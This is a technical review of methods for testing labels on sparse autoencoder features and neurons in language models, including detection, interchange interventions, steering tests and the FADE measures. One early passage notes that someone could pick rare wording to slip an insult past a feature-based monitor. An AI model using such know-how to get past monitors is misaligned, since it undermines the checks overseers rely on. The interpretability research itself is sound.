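*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests the label "reasoning" by inserting tokens into text to see whether they alone activate the feature, and by using a language model to search for counterexamples. If the label were true, the feature should stay inactive when a few typical words are added to text without any reasoning, and stay active when a piece of reasoning is reworded. The version that appeared at ICML in 2026 reports that some paraphrases of the most strongly activating passages suppress the feature. It concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse autoencoders can favour simple correlates of reasoning.

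An ordinary detection test would be unlikely to reveal this. The activating excerpts would contain both reasoning and its usual vocabulary, while most of the random non-activating texts would contain neither, so the label "reasoning" would separate them well. Only texts that contain one without the other can show which of the two the feature responds to.

Other recent work covered in a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues uses contrasts on a larger scale. CE-Bench, by Gulko, Peng and Kumar, tests SAE features with contrasting stories, and a 2026 study by Fereidouni and colleagues examines how well features separate concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these as checks on different aspects of a feature's specificity. Such benchmarks complement tests of individual labels but cannot replace them, because a feature that separates two concepts well may still have a label that describes the wrong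 difference between them.

Adversarial inputs are a harder case because someone has chosen them to make a description fail. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the robustness of SAE concept representations, motivated by the need to monitor what a model represents internally. For monitoring, even an accurate estimate of precision on natural text may be the wrong figure, because a person who wants to get an insult past the monitor will look for wording that doesn't activate the feature, however rare that wording is in the corpus.

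## Testing a label by intervening on the unit

The tests described so far all compare a label with the texts on which a unit fires. They would give the same results even if the unit had no effect on the rest of the model. To test a claim about how the unit affects the model's output, researchers have to change the unit's activation as the model runs and see whether and how the output changes.

### Copying a year from one run into another

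Huang and colleagues designed such a test for the GPT-2 XL labels whose precision and recall they had measured. The test requires a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept in the label. For a neuron labelled "years", they suggest the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year and the correct continuation is Y + 1.

The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded value and letting the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not control the year on this task, even if it fires on every year in the corpus.

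This procedure is an *interchange intervention*. The *source* is the prompt that supplies the value (here, the one about 2000), and the *base* is the prompt that receives it (the one about 2023). Let a(s) be the neuron's activation on source s, and let M(b, a ← a(s)) be the model's answer to base b when the neuron has that activation. The label's claim is that

M(b, a ← a(s)) = M(s)

for every pair of prompts b and s. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of tested pairs for which this is true. If the answer follows the source in 64 of 256 pairs, for example, the accuracy is 25%.

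Copying a value has the advantage that the neuron takes that value on some real text, whereas setting it to an arbitrary large number may push the model into a state that no text would produce. The combination of values can still be unusual, because all the other neurons keep the values that suit 2023.

### Neurons chosen by label, by activation and at random

Huang and colleagues tested labels in groups. They picked six concepts that cover about 80,000 (27%) of the GPT-2 XL labels and wrote two tasks for each concept, because two neurons with the same vague label may have different functions. For instance, one in the first layer might detect numbers, while one in a middle layer compares them.

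| Concept | Share of all labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; deciding whether one year is before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Putting a verb into the past tense; deciding whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing the pronoun that fits a name; naming the state that a governor led |
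| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a verb's tense to fit a phrase such as "last night"; naming the next day of the week |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choosing a verb that agrees with a noun; choosing a pronoun that agrees with a noun |

For each task, they checked that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for at least 30 words that fit the template, then paired the resulting prompts at random to make 256 tests. They swapped activations at the word itself, such as a country's name, in the first half of the model, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, in the second half.

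They swapped the activations of groups of neurons at once, from 1% of those available up to all of them, and compared three ways of choosing the group. The first took the neurons whose labels matched the concept with the highest confidence, as scored by GPT-4. The second took neurons that were highly active on words for the concept and much less active on the other words in the test prompts. The third chose neurons at random.

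The random groups are an essential control because swapping enough neurons will change the answer whatever their labels are, and because two randomly paired prompts may have the same correct answer in a task with few possible answers.

On most tasks, the GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones, so the labels would be little help in deciding which neurons to edit. The only exception was neurons with labels about numbers, which had more effect than random ones but far less than neurons chosen by their activations.

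Activation-based selection had a slightly unfair advantage, because it used activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from other text. But units chosen by label also rarely did better than random groups, which had no such advantage.

The tasks seem able to detect neurons that matter. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, though that is still 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swapping had an effect only when it covered several consecutive layers. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. They treat success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, and each failure as a reason to be less confident in it.

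They conclude that individual neurons are not the best units for studying how a model's internal representations affect its behaviour. This makes the result hard to apply to SAE features, which are meant to gather information spread over many neurons.

### Scoring the text that a changed feature produces

An interchange intervention needs a task for each concept, and the model has to be good at that task. A label such as "formal legal language" has no obvious task. Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem with *intervention scoring*, which works on freely generated text. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A scorer then estimates how likely the label is as a description of each continuation.

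If z is the label, g is a normal continuation and i is one generated with the change, the score is

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where E stands for the average over many prompts and continuations, and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the label after reading the text. Suppose the scorer gives the label "fruits and vegetables" a probability of 0.1% after the normal text and 1% after the changed text. That pair contributes the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the change makes the label no more likely, the score is around zero. Because the same label appears in both terms, a long or oddly worded label, which would have a low probability after any text, is not automatically penalised.

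The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only to continue text. Its prompt contains several passages, each followed by a statement that the passage "contains an amplified amount of" something, such as numbers or references to Asia. The passage under test is followed by the same wording, and the researchers record the probability the model gives to the label coming next.

### Holding the strength fixed

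A strong enough change can make almost any feature look easy to interpret. If a researcher pushes a feature so hard that the model writes "the the the" after every prompt, the label "the word 'the'" will fit perfectly, although the feature may do nothing of the kind at its normal strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strengths. They define strength by how much the change alters the model's predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

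σ = E[Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))]

Here p(t) is the normal probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the change, the sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary, and E is the average over prompts. The divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same. If a model normally gives each of two tokens a 50% chance and the change shifts these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is about 1.61.

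For each feature, the researchers search for the size of change that brings the average divergence to within 10% of a chosen value. This equalises the total disturbance, so they can compare features whose activations have different scales. However, a feature may never have the resulting activation on real text.

Paulo and colleagues make the prompts from 40 passages taken from across the feature's activation range, cutting each one off at the first token that activates the feature. The intervention therefore begins where the feature would have started to fire anyway. Ten of the prompts go to the explainer and 30 to the test. Each continuation is at most eight tokens long.

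The labels also come from the feature's effects. The explainer, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, receives the ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rises most when the feature changes. In one example, these tokens include "4", "10", "40" and "one", and the label is "numbers". The explainer does not receive the longer continuations that the scorer uses to test the label.

### Random controls and the "reputation" feature

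Paulo and colleagues ran two controls on Gemma 2 9B. In one, they shuffled the labels so that each feature had another's label. In the other, they labelled and scored the features of an SAE with 131,072 random directions. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both controls, and the gap between real and random features widened as the interventions got stronger. The random features had no describable effect on the output even in the model's last layers, where real features scored best.

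This is reassuring after the BERT experiment, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Paulo and colleagues also compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores. At layer 32, the correlation was slightly negative, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their effects. In early layers, intervention scores were low throughout and had little correlation with fuzzing scores. Layer 41 also showed little correlation, for reasons they say are unclear.

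Each feature had two labels, one written from the texts that activate it and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. The negative correlation is between the scores of these two labels, so it is not evidence that a label scoring well on fuzzing would score badly on intervention.

The "reputation" feature of Gemma 2 9B fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. It is easier to describe by its effects because the words it promotes form a simple pattern, while the texts that activate it need not share any particular word or topic. Its detection score is only 0.6, roughly midway between the scores of random labels and the median label in the main tests.

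Paulo and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as models improve. An explainer may be unable to predict what a very capable subject model will write, but it might still easily describe the words a feature promotes. They also cite work suggesting that causal evidence holds up better when the data change, although their experiment did not test labels on a new kind of text.

### Labels written from outputs

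Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two cheaper ways of writing labels from a feature's effects. Their *VocabProj* method does not require running the subject model at all. A language model turns its final internal state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. VocabProj applies this last step directly to the feature's direction v:

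w = W LayerNorm(v)

W is the matrix the model uses to calculate logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The result, w, has one score per token. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label.

VocabProj only predicts what an intervention would do, and it skips all the layers between the feature and the output, which may use the feature in other ways. *TokenChange* includes those layers by intervening on the feature while the model runs. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions, then give the explainer the 20 tokens at each extreme.

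To test whether a label correctly describes a feature's effect on the model's output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature while the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They use four strengths, set by KL divergence, which gives 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 by amplifying two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that best matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

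The input test is the pass-or-fail test described earlier, run on sentences that a language model writes from the label. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test. The two columns cover different models and kinds of unit, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method of writing the label | Input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, SAE features in Gemma 2 2B |
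|---|---|---|
| From the strongest activating texts | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 54.9% |
| Approximate result of guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

Labels written from inputs did better than labels written from outputs on the input test, but worse on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models and features they tried, with gaps sometimes as large as 15 to 30 percentage points.

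All the figures for the output test include lucky guesses. Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised about 24% of the sets with labels from activating texts and about 35% with VocabProj labels. The judge would therefore have had to guess for most features with either kind of label.

The test is also easier than it looks because the two wrong sets come from random features, which will usually be about something quite different. A label such as "military history" could pass even if the feature promotes only the word "war". Taking the wrong sets from the feature's close neighbours would test the label's precision more strictly, just as hard negatives are a stricter test than random texts in detection.

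### Combining inputs and outputs

Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. When the explainer received both the activating texts and the VocabProj tokens, its labels for the Gemma features passed the input test 66.9% of the time, compared with about 57% when it received only the activating texts. The tokens a feature promotes apparently help an explainer describe when the feature fires. The combinations of all three methods also did better on the output test than any single method.

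The best way to combine the methods depended on the test. Giving the explainer all the raw data generally worked best on the input test, but on the output test it was consistently better to write a separate label with each method and join the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to format, because the input test favours long labels, while a concise label is easier to match with a set of generated texts.

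To see how the two kinds of label differ, they read both labels for 100 features, choosing only labels that had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the labels were similar. In 23, the output label described a more general version of the concept in the input label. In another 23, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with the feature mentioned earlier that fires on business text and promotes "war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In one, the input label was about notable places, organisations and events, and the output label was about self-reflection and purpose. The share of unrelated pairs could well be different among labels not selected this way.

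Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The earlier experiment that revived supposedly dead features used tokens and labels from VocabProj and TokenChange. For 73% of the revived features, a prompt with just one of those tokens after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the feature. So for many features, the words they promote or suppress are also words that activate them.

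Both methods express a feature's effects as tokens, which suits a feature that promotes "war" but not one that tracks a word's position in a sentence. VocabProj was weaker in early layers, probably because the model does more computation between those features and the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not ask whether a feature promotes or suppresses its concept, which someone who wants to steer a model would need to know.

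### Features that direct attention

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) extend the idea behind VocabProj and do without written labels. They infer a feature's likely roles from the weights of the SAE and the subject model, then switch the feature off to check those roles.

An SAE feature has a *decoder* direction, which it adds to the model's activations, and an *encoder* direction, which determines when it fires. VocabProj uses the decoder direction. Liu and Deng compare the decoder direction with the tokens the model can output, and the encoder direction with the tokens it takes in. They call a feature semantic if its ten best-matching tokens are spelled alike and have similar meanings for the model, and if a few tokens stand out from the rest. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B matches "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

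By this standard, an average of 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent group of output tokens. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by eye, so the other three quarters are not necessarily meaningless. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changed little when they moved the thresholds.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features promote a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. Many early features respond to a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the model. This suggests that labels based on input words suit early features in Llama, and labels based on output words suit late ones. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix to take in tokens and to predict them, both kinds of feature are common in the early and late layers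 and less common in the middle.

Liu and Deng tested whether the weights predict real effects by setting semantic features to zero on the text that activated them most. They paired each one with a control, a non-semantic feature of matching size that fired at the same position. Across 16 rounds of tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its best-matching token more than removing the control did in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for controls.

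These differences are large, but the test favours the prediction because it uses each feature at its strongest and measures the effect on the token that the weights single out. It confirms that the feature affects that token, but not that this is the feature's most important effect.

Liu and Deng also found features whose effects would not show up in any list of tokens. Models move information between tokens through *attention heads*. At each token, a head forms a query, compares it with keys from that token and earlier ones, and takes most of its information from the best matches. Liu and Deng combined features' decoder directions with the weights of the heads in the next layer to identify features that should focus a token's query on a few targets and features that should make a token's key match many queries.

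Switching these features off had the predicted effect. For features that focus queries, the median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for a matched control, depending on the layer and model. For features that attract queries, it was 9 to 37 times as large. An explainer given activating texts could describe where such a feature fires, and VocabProj would list some tokens, but both labels would leave out the feature's effect on where the next layer attends.

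Semantic features and features that direct attention overlap considerably. In the Gemma models, semantic features tend to be less involved in attention than the others, but in the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens can be more involved. Liu and Deng suggest that recognising a token and passing the information on may require a lot of attention in those layers.

### Features chosen for steering

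So far, labels written from inputs have mostly done poorly as claims about outputs, though a 2026 study found some that did well. The study was a response to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares methods of making a model's output include a given concept. *AxBench* concluded that even simple methods work better than SAEs. Telling the model in a prompt to include the concept worked much better than SAEs.

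The benchmark took its SAE labels from Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels and the choice of features were partly to blame. They matched SAE features with human-written tags rather than labels written by a language model. The tags came from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects including sports, cooking and law. A post about baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb".

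For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature fires. They predicted that a post had a given tag if this share was above a threshold between 5% and 95%, and used the threshold that worked best. They then scored the match with an adjusted form of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with the tag that the feature picks out, FP is the number it picks out that lack the tag, and FN is the number with the tag that it misses. In ordinary F1, c is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen chose c so that every tag is scored as if only one post in 1,000 had it. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive then counts as about ten. This gives low scores to features that fire on many unrelated posts, a fault that an evenly balanced test might not reveal.

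They discarded rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. For each pair, they fixed the feature at one of 20 high activations while Gemma 2 9B responded to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. This matters because, as *AxBench* noted, earlier work had found that stronger control over a model's output tends to damage its other abilities.

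With these pairs, steering worked much better than the benchmark had reported for SAEs. On several forums, it did about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. It still did worse than prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether responses included the concept, which is the rating that depends on the label.

Jørgensen and Hansen had selected the features using a measure of influence on the output, which could have made the labels more likely to be right about outputs, but removing that step made only a modest difference. Features chosen purely because they fired on posts with a certain tag also made the model write about that tag's subject. Jørgensen and Hansen call these features "surprisingly causal" of their labels, since a correlation with inputs does not guarantee any effect on outputs.

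Some of the improvement came from the features rather than the labels. When they kept the original Neuronpedia labels, features chosen by their method still steered better than features chosen at random. Their method therefore seems to find features that are easy to steer with, as well as giving them better labels. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, whereas the benchmark had used a single setting for all of them.

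Simpler labels may have helped too. Prompting also improved when the concept was a Stack Exchange tag instead of a Neuronpedia label, possibly because a word like "baseball" is easier for the model to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that simpler labels can't explain the whole result, because steering narrowed the gap with prompting in the concept ratings.

They developed the method on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a held-out layer and four held-out forums, so they probably didn't just tune it to fit the test. But the 50 best matches on each forum are a tiny fraction of the SAE's roughly 131,000 features, and common topics are probably among the easiest concepts to find and steer. The result shows that an input label can be an accurate output label for well-chosen features. It doesn't show how often this is true of the millions of labels already published.

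The ratings can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that the language model had rated 0 for including the concept, though they were plainly about the label's subject or a closely related one. In those cases, the intervention had worked and the label was right or nearly right, but the test counted them as failures.

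## Whether simulation or intervention should decide

Researchers disagree about which kind of test should decide whether a label is right. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call scoring by predicted activations "entirely correlational" and warn that it may miss a feature's effects on the output. Yet they count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, which is also a test of activations.

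### The argument for intervention

The argument for intervention starts from the uses people have for labels. Huang and colleagues name model editing, safety assessment and bias detection, which all require knowing what the model will do. The second premise is that a unit can carry information that the model ignores. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a feature of Gemma 2 9B with a relatively high score for mutual information, a measure of statistical association, but only a weak effect when used for steering. If both premises are true, a label that only predicts activations is not enough, because editing the unit may not change what the model does.

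The conclusion follows, but it doesn't apply to every use, because the first premise doesn't. An alarm that monitors a feature, for example, doesn't depend on what the feature does next. And under the second premise, activation evidence is still needed but is not enough on its own, as the feature that promotes "war" in business texts showed.

A further argument for intervention is that causal evidence holds up better when the data change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether a model's answers will be correct on tasks such as symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. One method checks whether the internal variables that drive the answer have taken the right values, and another makes its prediction from those values. On unfamiliar kinds of data, both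 did better than methods that ignore a feature's causal role.

This supports the argument only indirectly, since the researchers were predicting correct answers, not testing labels. Interventions can also be fragile. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that steering is sensitive to the input and brittle on unfamiliar data. A label that passes an intervention test on a few prompts may therefore fail on others.

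### The argument for activation scores

Most labels describe only when a unit fires. "Days of the week" doesn't predict how a neuron affects the output, so a researcher who wants to test the label by intervention has to add a prediction, for example that the neuron controls the model's answer when it is asked which day comes next. If intervening on the neuron doesn't change the answer, the added prediction was wrong, but the neuron may still fire on every day of the week. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which concerns vision models, makes the related objection that existing intervention checks mainly identify the inputs or neurons a model relies on and do not evaluate whether a description matches what a neuron does.

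An intervention can also miss a unit's effect when another unit does the same job. Suppose two neurons both track the year and the later layers use whichever activation is higher. Setting only one of them to zero changes nothing, although the model uses both. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable when the model uses it.

The opposite error is also possible. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changes the answer through a route that was dormant before the edit. Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers. The first is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 on real text, but changing it would change the output. Copying the value along the direction that weights both numbers equally, (1, 1)/√2, from a positive review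 into the run on a negative one changes the negative review's state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes, so the direction appears to control sentiment, even though the model never used either number on real text.

Another difficulty is that the result of an intervention depends on the steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried a range of strengths up to 20. The search failed to find the intended change in behaviour 2.7% of the time at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 46% of the time at layer 36. Stopping at a lower strength would have produced more failures for the same features and labels.

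Better controls address some of these objections. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for features, scores a feature by how much it increases the target concept beyond the unmodified model or a random direction of equal size, whichever produces more of the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. When researchers edit an SAE feature, they should keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because losing it could itself change the output. But none of these controls reveals a backup pathway, which researchers can find only by changing several units together.

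### What a failed intervention shows

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single GPT-2 XL neuron changed the answer in the expected way. Bad labels don't seem to be the whole explanation, because neurons chosen by their activations, without labels, failed too. This suggests that single neurons in GPT-2 XL affect the answer too weakly to pass the test, and that even a neuron with a perfect label would probably have failed.

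How much a failure should count against a label depends on how often true labels pass. Suppose that a label has a 50% chance of being true, and that true labels pass a single-neuron test 2% of the time and false ones 1%. After a failure, the chance that the label is true is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.99), or 49.7%, so the failure is almost no evidence against the label. If true labels passed 80% of the time and false ones 10%, a failure would reduce the chance to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

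The tests on groups are more informative, because groups chosen by activation did far better than groups chosen by label. Both kinds of group were drawn from the same neurons, so weak neurons can't explain the difference, and the labels must be at least partly at fault.

Part of the disagreement is about what a label means. For their intervention test, Huang and colleagues read a label as the claim that the neuron passes the concept on to the model's output. On that reading, a neuron too weak to change the answer has a false label by definition. But GPT-4 wrote these labels from lists of tokens and activations, with no information about outputs. It seems fairer to say that the test refutes a claim about outputs that readers might infer from the label. Whether the neuron responds to the concept in the input is a question for the precision and recall tests, which many of these labels also failed.

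Interventions on single SAE features are more likely to succeed than interventions on single neurons. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) steered a model with one feature at a time to make it follow formatting instructions. Results varied, but the best feature for writing in capitals scored 81.61%, which was higher than the score with the explicit instruction. If single features can have effects this large, a failed test is stronger evidence against the label of an SAE feature than against the label of a neuron.

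### A feature that fires on function words

EleutherAI found a feature for which activation scores fail instead. The feature, L4_12420 in the language model Pythia, is near the end of a circuit (a set of connected features) involved in a task about biographies. The explainer, Llama 3 70B, described the feature as firing on punctuation and on function words such as prepositions and conjunctions, and identified no pattern in the tokens before them. After receiving the tokens that the feature promotes most, which were all forms of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", it revised its label.

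The label "function words and punctuation" fits the activating texts, but it would have low precision if the feature doesn't activate on most function words in ordinary text. It also omits what makes the feature worth knowing about. The label "feminine pronouns" would probably fail a detection test, because the activating excerpts need not contain any.

EleutherAI gives the feature's true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To predict activations from this label, a scorer would have to do part of Pythia's computation, as with Gemma's "reputation" feature. A low score could then reflect the scorer's poor imitation of Pythia rather than a false label. EleutherAI concludes that such labels need causal scoring.

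The example is persuasive, although the list of promoted tokens came from the model's weights, not from an intervention. Every token on the list is feminine. If the feature does not promote "he" and "him", the label "gendered pronouns" is also too broad, and only an output test with hard negatives would reveal that.

A correct label can therefore fail either kind of test. A label that correctly describes when a neuron fires may fail an intervention test because a single neuron has too little effect on the model's output. The pronoun feature's label may fail a simulation test, even if it describes the feature's effect correctly, because the feature's activity is too hard to predict from text.

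### FADE's four measures

A third position is that the two kinds of score test different claims, so neither should overrule the other. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about inputs or about outputs, to be tested accordingly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) takes this approach, giving each label separate input and output scores. *SAEScientist-Bench* also measures activation and steering separately, but then averages them with a third score for how strongly the feature activates compared with the rest of the dictionary. A feature with scores of 100, 100 and 10 would have the same average as one that scores 70 on all three, so anyone choosing a feature to steer with should look at the steering score alone.

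Puri and colleagues built FADE to keep such differences visible. Two of its four measures are *clarity*, which tests whether texts written from the label activate the unit, and *purity*, which falls when unrelated texts activate it strongly.

*Responsiveness* uses the same formula as clarity, |2p − 1|, but on natural texts. Here p is the share of pairs in which a text that expresses the label activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't. Responsiveness can be high even when purity is low. Suppose 500 texts are ranked from highest to lowest activation, and the only five that express the label are at positions 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each of the five outranks most of the other 495 texts, so responsiveness is about 0.89. But 45 of the top 50 texts don't express the label, so purity is only 0.10.

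*Faithfulness*, in FADE's narrower sense of the word, is the output measure. The subject model continues 50 natural texts for 30 tokens each, with the unit's activation multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. For SAE features, which are usually at zero, the multiplier applies to the feature's maximum activation on the test data. A language model then judges which continuations express the label. If R₀ is the share that do when the unit is at zero, and R is the highest share at any setting,

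faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If 4% of continuations express the label at zero and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25.

The table compares four kinds of label for an SAE with 16,000 features. One consists of words that are common in the activating texts but rare elsewhere. Another lists the ten tokens that the feature most promotes, according to the model's weights.

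| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The promoted tokens scored highest on faithfulness and lowest on clarity. The team's labels scored best on the three input measures but were no more faithful than Neuronpedia's. Which labelling method a researcher would choose therefore depends on the measure used.

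The same happens with single features. For one feature that promotes words about trouble, a label listing "troubles", "difficulties" and "mischief" scored higher on faithfulness, while a label about the words "into" and "trouble" scored higher on clarity, because the feature fires most strongly on the phrase "into trouble".

The input measures can also conflict with each other. The research lab Transluce labelled a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label had a simulation score of 0.77 and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also fires on "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code. The top 10% of Transluce's labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

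In the team's other comparisons, average faithfulness was about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons. With 50 continuations, one extra success adds at least 0.02, so the neuron average is less than one extra success would add. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for single neurons. The gap between features and neurons is not a fair measure of their relative influence, because FADE multiplies a neuron's activation at the current token but an SAE feature's maximum activation, so the intervention on the feature may be much stronger.

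The faithfulness measure has other weaknesses. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit units that suppress a concept, and that they don't check whether the changed text is still grammatical or meaningful, which is a concern when a feature is set to 50 times its maximum. To save computation, they ran the faithfulness test only on units that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. The label "promotes feminine pronouns" might well score below that limit for EleutherAI's feature, and FADE would then skip the one test the label could pass. Users can lower the limit, and it makes sense to do so when they are looking for features to steer with.

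### What activations leave undecided

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines why activations are a poor guide to effects. It studies discovery scores, which rank features by how their activations vary with some behaviour, for example by correlation. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Switching off the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

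Their theoretical argument is easiest to follow with a model that has two internal numbers, which are equal on every natural text. The model's output equals the second number, and nothing in the model uses the first. Raising the first number by 1 therefore has no effect on the output, though a researcher might expect the output to rise by 1 because the two are perfectly correlated on natural text. A different model whose output equals the first number would produce the same data on natural text, so no statistic from that data could distinguish the two models. More text would not help unless the two numbers sometimes differed.

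The same reasoning applies to simulation, detection and fuzzing, which also rely on ordinary runs of the model and don't measure its output. Even a high score on these tests cannot by itself establish a claim about the model's output.

Running an intervention is not the only way to get the missing information. Guo and colleagues define a feature's *intervention attribution* as

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

Here Δ is the planned change to the model's activations, and the gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the two and averaging over prompts estimates the effect of the change. A single backward pass per prompt provides the gradients for every feature.

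They compared this estimate with predictions from a linear probe, which assume that a feature's correlation with the output will carry over to an intervention. Across GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the median attribution was 2.8–4.6% of the size the probe predicted. When switching off a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

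The probe's figure looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, and many of the features never fire there, so it predicts that switching them off will have no effect. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions, which removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

The estimate also helps with choosing features. In 28 comparisons at each feature's maximum activation, attribution ranked the feature with the largest real steering effect first 16 times, the discovery score three times, and the probe once. But the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change. At five times the maximum activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. FADE's multipliers of 10 and 50 are far outside the range where the estimate is reliable.

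The experiments cover eleven tasks and one layer per model, and use no labels. A large attribution means that a feature affects the probability of "Turkish", but the feature could be about Turkey, languages or something else. Attribution can therefore find features worth intervening on, but their labels still need to be tested separately.

### Matching the score to the use

Detection and fuzzing on unseen text are enough for most features when people use the labels for browsing, except for features like the pronoun one, where a list of promoted tokens helps more than a better input score.

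An alarm based on a feature needs only evidence about the feature's inputs, including hard negatives and how often the texts it is meant to catch occur naturally. If the alarm goes off only above a certain activation, simulation is also useful because it tests how well the label predicts activation strength.

For steering, the score that matters comes from an output test at the strength the user intends to apply. The test should compare the feature's effect with that of a random direction of the same size and check that the text is still coherent. Activation scores can help make a shortlist of features, though gradients will probably make a better one.

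Removing a behaviour by switching a feature off requires evidence from both simulation and intervention. The intervention should switch the feature off, since amplifying it may have quite different effects. But switching it off does nothing on texts where it was already inactive, so whoever makes the change also needs to know whether the feature is active in all the cases that matter.

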